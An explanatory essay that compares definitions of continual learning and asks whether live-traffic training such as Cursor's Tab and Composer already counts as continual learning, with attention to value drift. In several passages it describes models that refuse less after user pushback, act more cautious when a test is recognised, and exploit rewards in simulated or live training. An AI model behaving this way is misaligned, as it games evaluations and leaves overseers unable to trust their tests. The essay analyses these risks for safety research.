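# Whether current AI deployment practices already amount to continual learning

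## What the claim says and what would count against it

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep learning from a stream of experience while people use it, not only while its developer trains it. Humans learn this way all their lives, but on the usual account most AI systems don't. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of someone who explains a topic to a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), later opens a new conversation, and finds that the model doesn't remember the first one, unless the product has some way of keeping notes. Writing about the future of AI therefore often assumes that continually learning AI systems do not yet exist.

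Research on value drift, a change after release in what a system tends to pursue, permit or refuse, relies heavily on this premise. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the hypothesis that an AI that starts with the aims its developers intended will generally lose them after enough modifications. Their example, set "several years from now", is a system called Agent-0, whose long-term memory lets it pick up new research topics over months and changes its propensities in the process. The timing matters because, if no system today learns after release, researchers can study drift only through scenarios and laboratory substitutes. If some systems already do, researchers can measure drift in deployed products now, and a safety test done before release may no longer describe the system people are using.

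People who think continual learning has yet to arrive do not always hold that view firmly. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026) treats it as a future development, both in its title and in its warning that much of AI evaluation and alignment will fail once models become dynamic. Yet the same slides give two present-day examples of "weak continual learning": fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) and learning within a single conversation. Whether continual learning already exists evidently depends on how the term is defined.

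### How a model reaches its users

A language model is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to an input. A checkpoint is one saved version of those weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops adjusting the weights. Evaluators, who may work for the developer or for a government institute, then test the frozen checkpoint for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Their report is useful because users get the same checkpoint. The developer may meanwhile collect feedback and train a successor, but it goes through its own tests before anyone uses it.

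The Initiative's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. In the usual sequence, users work with an unchanging CodeBot for months until version two arrives. In the continual sequence, CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so the model at month six differs from both the month-one model and the model that passed the tests. Suppose CodeBot refuses some security-related requests and users push back, many of them professionals with good reasons. A model that learns from what satisfies users will learn that pushback usually comes from legitimate people and will refuse less often, even though no one attacked it or decided that it should be more permissive.

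A model with fixed weights can still use what a person has just told it. The model reads a context window, the text it can take in at once while producing an answer, which in a chat includes the conversation so far. A correction in the third message therefore affects the fourth answer. A session is one continuous interaction that shares a single context window, and the next session begins with an empty window. Some products add an external store, such as files, notes or a database, which the system writes to and can read in later sessions.

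The Initiative does not count using the context window or the document store as continual learning, because neither changes the weights. It draws the line there because people can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. Other researchers draw the line elsewhere.

### Three definitions

The oldest definition comes from machine learning and concerns tasks learned in sequence. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states it formally. Training data arrive as tasks T₁ to T_K, each with its own distribution of examples and its own loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. At step k, the model trains on task k with partial or no access to data from earlier tasks. The aim is to keep the sum of the expected losses on tasks 1 to k low. The obstacle is catastrophic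 forgetting, in which training on the new task changes weights that the old tasks relied on, and performance on those tasks collapses.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines R(i, j) as a system's accuracy on task j after it has finished stage i. Forgetting is measured by backward transfer, the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over every task k before the last, where K is the final stage. A model that scores 80% on a task just after learning it and 50% at the end of the sequence has lost 30 points on that task, and a negative average indicates catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer compares R(k − 1, k), the system's accuracy on task k before training on it, with R(0, k), the base model's accuracy on the same task. It measures whether earlier learning helps with later tasks.

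This definition does not require deployment. Hou and colleagues identify three usually unstated assumptions in the classical work: learning happens in a dedicated training stage before release, a model's abilities are in its weights, and updates are gradient steps (small changes to the weights that reduce the loss) on external data. A company that trains a model to follow instructions and then trains it again with rewards already has a continual-learning problem before release. So does a company that builds each version on the last. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses the term this way, for updates that the model's provider performs centrally every few weeks or months rather than after each interaction. If the term is used this way, the premise is false, but we learn little about drift from that, because the worry is about changes that no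 one has reviewed.

Forgetting has also become less central as a test of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* observes that large language models go through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Larger networks also have less interference. Some overwriting is desirable, because when a fact about the world changes, a system should replace the old belief and leave related ones alone. This is why *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines continual learning as growing competence while the world changes.

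In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, definitions of continual learning emphasize whether learning ever ends. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for settings in which the best agents never stop learning. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives a small example. A network with 32 units, trained by gradient steps, is a continual learner unless the step size shrinks to zero, in which case the network settles permanently on one set of weights.

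Some writers on AI safety use a much looser criterion, under which an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. These can be updates to the weights, a file of notes, a set of tools or the program that surrounds the model. Whether a system meets this criterion is close to a yes-or-no matter, but how effective a continual learner it is depends on whether it updates constantly, how efficiently it gains new and useful knowledge and abilities, and whether it keeps the abilities it had. An update is persistent if it does not revert, whereas what a model picks up in a conversation is lost when the session closes. Persistence is also a matter of degree, because a lesson that stays in a very long context window throughout a task of several months has lasted long enough to be useful. Hou and colleagues also make persistence the test for learning at the time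 of use. A system that tries many answers and picks the best improves one reply, but it is not continually learning unless it stores something that changes the system afterwards.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) replaces the single threshold with three levels, based on where a system keeps what it gains from experience. With in-context continual learning (CL1), the system accumulates information over the turns of one session and loses it when the session ends. With storage-based continual learning (CL2), it keeps information in an external store that it can read in later sessions. With parameter-based continual learning (CL3), experience after release changes the system's own parameters, typically its weights, and the changes last across sessions. A system may combine these levels.

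In their notation, z is the internal state of a system after turn t of session s, where a turn is one exchange of input and output. The state may include earlier messages, stored memories, the weights and anything else that affects behaviour. After each turn, an update mechanism changes z based on the input x, the output y and any feedback r from the environment. Given a new input x, the system draws its output from p(· | z, x), the probability distribution over possible outputs for that state and input. In a frozen system, z stays the same as at release through every turn of every session, so the distribution of outputs depends only on x.

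Suppose a user mentions being vegetarian and then asks for dinner ideas. A frozen system answers as if the user had never mentioned it. At CL1, the remark changes z, which changes the suggestions until the session ends. At CL2, the change persists into a session the following week. At CL3, the user's reactions change the weights, and if many people share those weights, other users may notice a difference too.

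"Frozen" therefore has two conflicting meanings in this literature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers a chatbot with fixed weights frozen, while Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the same chatbot no longer frozen once its second answer depends on the first. Neither usage is wrong, but a good part of the dispute over the premise is about which one matters.

A change in z can also leave the system's values unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish the full state from a behavioural profile, a coarser description of the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses or how honest it is). Adding a customer's billing record to the store changes z and the system's answers to questions about the bill, but it need not make the system more or less honest.

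### Where the definitions differ

Much of the disagreement is about six dimensions. The most visible is whether the weights, an external store, or only the text in the context window changes. Hou and colleagues describe a trade-off between writing to the weights and keeping notes. Writing to the weights is resource-intensive and the result is hard to interpret, but recall is stable. Notes take few resources and are readable, but each use depends on the system finding the right one.

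The frequency of updates varies from every turn of a conversation to every few months. Chan describes a world in which each Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute. Each update would affect only one company's model, so the models would diverge, whereas at present an update to a shared model reaches all its users at once.

Perhaps the most contested question is who triggers the update. Behdin and colleagues concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way of learning, but object that people outside the system usually decide when it happens and what it should correct. They would count it as genuine continual adaptation if the system itself started it. To someone worried about drift, the human decision looks more like a safeguard than a defect, because it lets a developer refuse the update.

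Duration ranges from a single input to the indefinite future. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* includes in its comparison a method that adjusts weights while the model reads an input and resets them before the next, so weight changes do not always last. The remaining dimension is how much the system learns, which covers both how much more competent it becomes and how far it moves from the version evaluators saw. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn in use, calls updates unbounded when they can take a system arbitrarily far from its tested checkpoint. According to the essay, the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and people cannot read what they contain, and more severe still when many copies of a system share opaque memories.

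### Five practices that test the premise

Five practices bear on the premise. In reinforcement learning on live user traffic, a company trains its model on users' reactions to the deployed version, then deploys the updated model. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab is updated this way about every two hours. Frequent model releases replace one checkpoint with another. Fine-tuning services let customers train a private version of a provider's model on their own examples. Test-time training changes some of a model's weights by gradient steps while it processes an input. Persistent user memory stores facts and preferences from one session and supplies them to the model in later ones.

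| Practice | Sequence of tasks without forgetting | Any persistent update during deployment | Levels of Pacchiardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on live traffic | Yes, if each round starts from the last checkpoint | Yes | CL3 if the loop counts as automatic; otherwise a series of releases |
| Frequent releases | Yes, if each version builds on the last | Only if experience in use shaped the new version | Outside the levels |
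| Fine-tuning services | Yes, if the customer trains in successive rounds | Only if the examples come from use | Outside the levels |
| Test-time training | No, if the weights reset | Only for as long as the changed weights last | CL3 only if the change outlasts the session |
| Persistent user memory | No, because the weights stay fixed | Yes | CL2 |

Almost every practice in the table meets some of the definitions but not others. Memory meets both of the newer definitions but not the oldest. Releases and fine-tuning can meet the oldest, but Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude them as one-off acts that lack continuous, autonomous adaptation. Live training comes closest to meeting all the definitions, but the result depends on whether a rapid series of checkpoints counts as one learning system or many fixed ones.

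### Three readings of the premise

The sentence "continually learning systems do not yet exist" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each.

The premise, read most strictly, is that no deployed system updates at all. One product whose behaviour in a later session depends on an earlier session is enough to refute this, and chatbots with memory are such products. Anyone who defends the premise today must mean something narrower. Yet only the strict reading, if true, would leave research on drift with nothing to observe.

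A narrower reading is that no frontier system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, updates its weights from use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states this explicitly, saying that deployed models do not learn from their conversations and that continual learning at scale has not arrived for frontier models. Memory features do not contradict this claim, and neither does a specialised tool that trains on its users' reactions, unless that tool counts as a frontier system. A leading general-purpose model would refute the claim if its weights changed in response to live interactions without a separate cycle of training, testing and release. Outsiders would have trouble confirming such a case because, as the Initiative acknowledges, companies disclose little about how often they update their models. Even if the claim is true, it rules out only drift through the weights,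 and a system's behaviour could still change because of what it has stored.

The third reading is that systems may update, but none learns well from experience. Most of the public argument concerns this reading. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that developers would not solve within a few years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the problem may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. They disagreed about whether a system can get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does, not about whether chatbots can keep notes. The relevant evidence is measured improvement over a series of tasks, which benchmarks for continual learning try to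 capture.

That systems learn badly (the third reading) does not show that they don't change in practice (the first), or that there is no drift to study. A system can learn few useful skills from its users and still become more compliant with them. Where the weights are updated, bad learning may even make drift more likely, because a model's refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore erase its refusals along with its other abilities.

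## The view that deployed models remain frozen

The claim that deployed models remain frozen is strongest for large general models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, these models are trained and used at separate times. Companies release new versions, but each stays fixed until the next replaces it.

Safety testing depends on this separation. The Initiative's imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, passes its tests before release: it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. If CodeBot kept learning in use, it could refuse less often as users pushed back, and it could become more capable of harm as security researchers discussed vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. It could also learn to behave more cautiously when questions look like a formal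 test, so repeating the tests would not reveal these changes.

The Initiative considers this kind of learning fairly distant for frontier models. On this account, a chatbot that remembers a user's name only looks the name up, and its weights stay the same, so it isn't an early case of such learning. The distinction matters for safety because a stored note is much easier to remove than a pattern in the weights. A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since, whereas deleting one note leaves the others intact. This advantage shrinks when there are thousands of notes and nobody knows which one is causing a problem.

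### No path from conversation to weights

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains what a model loses when its weights stay the same. Language models have two kinds of memory, and both exceed a person's. The weights hold what the model learned from its training data, and a context window can hold the equivalent of a 300-page book. But the model only reads its weights while answering a question and doesn't change them, so whatever it has worked out during a conversation is lost at the end.

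The essay compares this with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. Such patients can follow a complicated discussion but remember nothing of it the next day. They rely on diaries and whiteboards, and chatbots' memory features serve roughly the same purpose. A model with fixed weights is, if anything, more limited, because it has no equivalent of the patients' ability to get better at motor skills, such as tracing a shape in a mirror, without remembering that they practised.

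*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers the possibility that good notes may be enough for continual learning. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and long context windows and good retrieval might likewise do the job of memory in a different way. The paper cautions, however, that a model reading its notes probably recombines concepts it already has, while changes to the weights could give it new ones.

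A developer can slowly incorporate conversations into a model's weights by saving them and training the next model on them. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this isn't continual learning. Suppose Anthropic added successful sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, to the training examples for its next model, and released a new model every month. The result might be a very strong coding agent, but according to the essay it still couldn't fully automate a job. Such training improves the system's world model, its general picture of how things work, but doesn't supply a world state, a running record of its current situation. The world state exists only in the temporary data that the model computes from its context window. A model trained on thousands of sessions may be better at repairing databases and still have no record that a particular team abandoned its old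 database on Tuesday.

This seems right as a point about usefulness. It matters less for drift, because a month of other people's sessions could make a model more permissive even if it had no information about any one user's situation.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about the lack of continual learning grew out of his attempts to use models for work. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending probably more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy up transcripts or pick clips to post. He rates the models five out of ten at such tasks. A human editor who started at that level would improve by noticing what the audience liked, but the user of a model can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong,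 a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes were.

He grants that models improve within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions become good after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. Summaries of the session don't preserve enough of it. For example, Claude Code sometimes reversed an optimisation that he and the model had taken a long time to find, because its summary left out the reason for it.

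Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning. He guesses that people learn a job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more experience for each improvement, but he regards these as differences of degree. He also thinks that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that companies haven't offered it as an easy-to-use feature. Greenblatt therefore agrees with Patel about what the products of the time did but disagrees about how hard it would be to change that.

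Patel's later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models were about to learn such skills on the job, most of this spending would be wasted. Patel accepts that it is cheaper to teach a common tool like Excel once than to have every copy of a model learn it again for every customer, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, when each laboratory prepares its slides differently. It isn't worth building a training programme for every such task.

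Patel nonetheless expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and he thought it would count as progress. He expected human-level learning to take another five to ten years. He compares systems with a capable employee throughout, so his evidence is mostly about how well they learn. A model whose weights changed every night could still fall far short of that standard.

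In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap by dividing the general intelligence of a well-educated adult into ten abilities worth 10% each. They gave GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tests for this ability include asking a system about fictional people it met 48 hours earlier, and checking whether it still uses the Oxford comma a week after a user asked for it. Testers must open a new session and switch off external tools.

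Under those rules, a model with fixed weights has nowhere to keep the information, so the zero mostly reflects the fixed weights and the decision not to count notes. Hendrycks and colleagues defend the rule by describing long context windows and retrieval as "capability contortions", which use one strength to hide a weakness and stop working well over weeks of accumulated material. That is a reasonable view of what memory should be, but the score won't persuade someone who thinks notes are memory. The score also dates from 2025. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, and the project's website gives no later scores. Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Hiscott judged in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that closing the gap would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

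### Whether notes can replace changes to the weights

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a more principled reason for holding that continual learning requires weight changes. Its central examples of continual learning are the human brain and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. Each has one process that chooses the next action and another that permanently changes its own parameters to improve later actions, so it becomes more competent the longer it runs.

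Language models acquire much of their ability by imitation, since they are first trained to predict the next piece of human text. Suppose someone trains a model to imitate a system like AlphaZero while that system is learning. The teacher's behaviour changes because its weights change over millions of steps, but the student's weights are fixed once its training ends. To keep up the imitation, the student would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only the temporary activity in its network, which Byrnes thinks can't be done in practice.

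In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, one reader replies that a model doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass through the network. It can write itself a note about where to look when a certain bug appears, and read the note later. Its training also isn't limited to imitation, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing notes that turn out to help.

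Byrnes responds with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The concepts in linear algebra build on one another, and nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. A human student would spend weeks on the books, and her brain would change until the sentences began to make sense. The model processes the books afresh for each word it writes, and it has a fixed number of layers, or successive stages of computation, in which to build one concept on another. In Byrnes's view, the model's own notes don't help, because they only add to the text it has to understand.

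The same reader concedes that current models would fail this test, but doubts that the obstacle is permanent. When a model writes down a conclusion, its first layers can process those words on the next pass, so a good note lets the model continue from there. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations suited to how it processes text. Nobody has run the experiment, which would be expensive.

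If Byrnes is right, the distinction between changing a model's weights and giving it notes is more than a convention, and a model with fixed weights isn't learning in the full sense, however good its notes are. But his argument covers only what a model can do while its weights are fixed. In the same discussion, he says that if a developer's program repeatedly gathered experience and trained the model on it, any continual learning would come from that program. He leaves open whether this could work. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that companies aren't doing this.

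### Why companies freeze their models

The better evidence that deployed models remain frozen is that companies have good reasons not to update them. One is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new material. Developers can limit it by mixing old examples with new ones, or by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. *Transformer* reports that adapters cope with small updates but not with large changes in skill. It also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, which conflicts with the view that larger networks suffer less interference. Until someone resolves this conflict, each update to a model with hundreds of millions of users carries a risk that is hard to estimate.

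A single fixed model is also cheaper to serve. A provider loads one copy of the weights onto its chips and processes many users' requests in a batch, so that each read of the weights from memory serves the whole batch. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. A hundred users can share that copy, but a hundred personal versions would take up 1.6 terabytes, and the provider could no longer batch the requests in the usual way. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that any method that gives users their own weights will face this problem, and that weight updates will appear first where many users can share them or where a large company will pay for its own version.

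This cost doesn't prevent developers from updating a single set of weights that everyone shares, but deciding what the model should learn is difficult. A user who stops replying, for example, may be satisfied or may have given up. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that existing methods still rely on people to supply neatly packaged data. A system that learned as humans do would have to collect its own data from new experiences and figure out what problem it was trying to solve. Some feedback would also be hostile, and if every reaction changed the weights, a determined group of users could teach the model to be racist.

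Training a shared model on customers' data also creates a privacy risk. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a shared model that learned from one company's documents might reveal them to a competitor. Separate weights for each customer would prevent that, but serving many versions costs more.

Testing is another reason to keep models frozen, because evaluators need time with a fixed version. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that machine learning students are taught to regard mixing training with testing as "almost a sin", and that the results of earlier safety tests may not hold for models that keep learning. Developers also want to know which change caused a new fault, and Liu warns that this becomes difficult when several parts of a system are learning at once.

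Most of these reasons apply less strongly to a product that does one thing. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, argues that the cost of continual learning grows as what a system has to remember becomes more general. A code-completion tool gets a fairly clear signal whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Its users can share one set of weights, and its developer has a narrower range of behaviour to test. If developers freeze models mainly because of cost and risk, the first exceptions should be tools like this, and Cursor Tab is one such exception.

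### How far the case reaches

Not all deployed AI systems remain frozen. Transformer notes that social media algorithms already adapt to users' interests in real time, at least in a loose sense. In industry, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a deep-learning feature from MVTec Software that adapts to changing production environments. Neither is a general-purpose language model, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that AI doesn't yet learn continually. They should specify this, because drift in a recommendation algorithm is also worth studying.

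For language models, this view rests on two claims. The first is that producing an answer leaves the model's weights unchanged. This is true of every ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, but not of experimental designs such as Titans and Hope. The second is that no separate process trains the model on what its users do and quickly gives them the updated model. Establishing this requires knowing what each company does, not just how transformers work, and it is already false of Cursor.

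For frontier models, the second claim is plausible but hard to check. The Initiative describes the weights of deployed models as fixed, but then says only that today's model "might be" identical to yesterday's, because companies disclose little about how often they update their models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* states flatly that no frontier model can learn by changing its weights while in use, but suggests that several leading companies are working on it. Outsiders may notice that a chatbot has begun to answer differently, but they usually can't tell whether the company has changed the weights or only the instructions it places before every conversation.

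The claim that nobody uses a model while it learns is true of a single checkpoint, but it offers limited reassurance. A company can serve one checkpoint to the public while it trains the next on the resulting conversations, and then swap them. Each user talks to a model with fixed weights however often the company does this. But an evaluator's report stays current for months if the swap happens twice a year, and goes out of date within hours if it happens every two hours.

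## The view that training on live user traffic is continual learning

Cursor, the company that swaps checkpoints every two hours, makes a code editor with AI built in. It has described two systems that train on their users' reactions: Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. In both, Cursor uses these reactions to update the deployed model's weights and sends the new weights to users within hours. Anyone who says that no deployed language model learns through its weights has to explain why these systems don't count.

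### How Tab learns from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough about what comes next, the editor displays a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

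Cursor wanted to reduce the number of wrong suggestions, which distract people. A more capable model helps only up to a point, because sometimes the programmer's next step cannot be predicted from the code. In those cases it is best to show nothing. In 2022 a rival product, GitHub Copilot, handled this with a separate filter, a small statistical model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show no suggestion.

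Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each outcome. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. That average is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so showing a suggestion is better than showing nothing only when the chance exceeds 25%. A developer can set any other threshold t by making the reward 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also depends on how long the suggestion is and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The model isn't given p, so it has to learn to estimate it, or at least learn whether it is above or below the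 threshold.

To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and here the policy is the Tab model. The model chooses with some randomness, users react, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change the weights:

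∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action, R for the reward, and π for the probability that the model gives to that action. ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward and averaging over many requests (the E in the formula) estimates how to change the weights to raise the average reward. Cursor can calculate this estimate from its logs, because it has the model's probabilities and knows whether the user pressed Tab.

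The resulting model became Cursor's default. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model and the number of requests is the same, then 100 old suggestions become 79, and the number accepted rises by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). On that reading, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to ignore. Tab had mostly learned from its users when to show no suggestion, which is a modest lesson.

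### Why each training step needs a new deployment

The theorem only works if the data are on-policy, meaning that the actions come from the version of the model that Cursor is currently training. Suppose the old version showed a certain suggestion half the time, and an update cuts this to 10%. The old logs contain the suggestion five times as often as the new version would produce it, so training on them unchanged gives users' reactions to it five times too much weight. Developers can correct for this by reweighting the old data, although that adds noise. Reweighting can't help with suggestions that the old version never made, because the logs contain no reactions to them.

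Cursor has to release each new version of its Tab model to users before it can take the next training step. In September 2025, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At that pace, Tab would go through 12 to 16 versions a day, each serving roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

A company normally finishes training a model before releasing it. With Tab, deployment is a step within the training algorithm, because users have to react to one version before Cursor can calculate the next. This gives people who call Tab a continual learner a better argument than the two-hour cycle alone, since a company could release a new model every two hours that had learned nothing from its users.

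### The same method on a much larger model

Composer is much larger than Tab, which has to be very small to respond while someone is typing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a trillion parameters, about 30 billion of which are active at a time. This makes it harder for a defender of the premise to argue that what works for a small autocomplete tool reveals little about large models, which would be a reasonable objection if Tab were the only example.

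*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training cycle. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and converts their responses into rewards. The training system then uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, not just a small adapter. Cursor tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

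Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it uses real users too because people are much harder to simulate than computers. A simulation can run the model's commands accurately, but it can't reproduce the person who reads the result and decides whether to keep it. Cassano adds that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks that earn a better reward there. Training on live traffic removes the difference between the training environment and the real one.

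Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users at the same time. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. With the new version, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the size of the test or the number of training cycles behind these gains. Cursor has enough users that a 2% effect is probably real, but the results don't show how much a single five-hour cycle contributes.

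Training on live traffic is also less efficient than training in simulation. In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, which gives a fairly precise signal. A live request produces only one attempt. Simulated training can also keep its chips busy by starting new attempts while it processes the old ones, though this means using slightly outdated data. Cursor's live training stays on-policy, meaning that it uses only data from the current version of the model, and Cassano says that this leaves its chips idle for long periods. Failed attempts in the product also annoy customers, rather than just wasting some computing time as they do in a simulation.

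Composer has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad model, and without users there is no feedback to train on. Cassano says that Composer learns to reason and use tools in simulated training, and that live training can then only refine what it has learned. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks, who was interviewed with him, calls the live stage "the cherry on top". Composer shows that a large model's weights can keep changing in response to use, but most of its abilities come from training done before anyone used it.

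### Comparing Cursor's systems with CodeBot

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative used CodeBot to illustrate a future in which models learn during deployment. Four months earlier, Cursor had described a coding assistant whose weights changed in response to users accepting or rejecting its suggestions. The feedback is much the same in both cases, so any argument for treating them differently has to rest on how the feedback is used to update the weights.

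| System | Feedback that changes the weights | How long the weights stay fixed | Test before users get the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBot in the usual sequence | Whatever the developers collect for version two | Months | Full evaluation |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
| Composer | Users' responses to its work | About five hours | Coding benchmarks and other test suites |
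| CodeBot in the continual sequence | Acceptances, rejections and corrections | No set period | None |

The period during which the weights stay fixed seems the less important difference, because any practical version of CodeBot would probably need one too. Individual reactions are very noisy. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time, slightly above the 25% threshold. The average reward for showing it is 0.05, but each reaction gives a reward of either 0.75 or −0.25. The average would take about 340 reactions to reach two standard errors above zero, the usual rough standard for ruling out chance. A model that updated after every click would mostly be following noise. Jackson and colleagues likewise report that Composer needs large batches of data to make any progress. So a real CodeBot would collect reactions for a while before changing its weights, as Tab does, and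 in this respect the two would differ only in how long they wait.

The test before release matters more, because it lets Cursor discard an update that makes Composer worse at coding. The continual CodeBot has no such safeguard. Someone worried about untested changes could fairly say that Composer isn't the kind of system they had in mind.

But testing has to fit into a five-hour cycle along with everything else, which leaves no time for the weeks of expert probing that a government institute might do. Jackson and colleagues mention tests for significant regressions, and the one they name measures coding ability. A change in how often Composer refuses requests, for example, wouldn't necessarily affect its score on that test.

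Small changes could also accumulate if each version only has to match the one before it. If a test can detect a drop of one percentage point but not one of a fifth of a point, fifty successive updates could each pass while the model lost ten points in total. At Composer's fastest pace, that would take about ten days. Cursor could prevent this by also comparing each new version with a much older one, but Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

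Another possible objection is that people still run the process. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that making learning automatic is much harder than making it continuous. Composer's cycle looks largely automatic, since Cursor releases four or five checkpoints a day and is unlikely to have a person study each one closely. But Cursor's engineers designed the reward and have rewritten it after finding that Composer had learned to exploit it. Composer is therefore a borderline case under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, which requires adaptation to be autonomous as well as continuous.

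Goedecke also points out that what a model has learned from use is in its weights, and there may be no way to transfer it when upgrading to a new model. This seems to apply to Composer. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, version 2.5 uses the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as version 2. This suggests that Cursor retrained the original open model rather than continuing from the version its users had helped to improve. If so, the chain of updates lasts only until the next major version, and earlier users affect that version only through the data and methods that Cursor carries over. Starting again has a safety advantage, because it removes any unwanted tendencies that had built up in the old weights.

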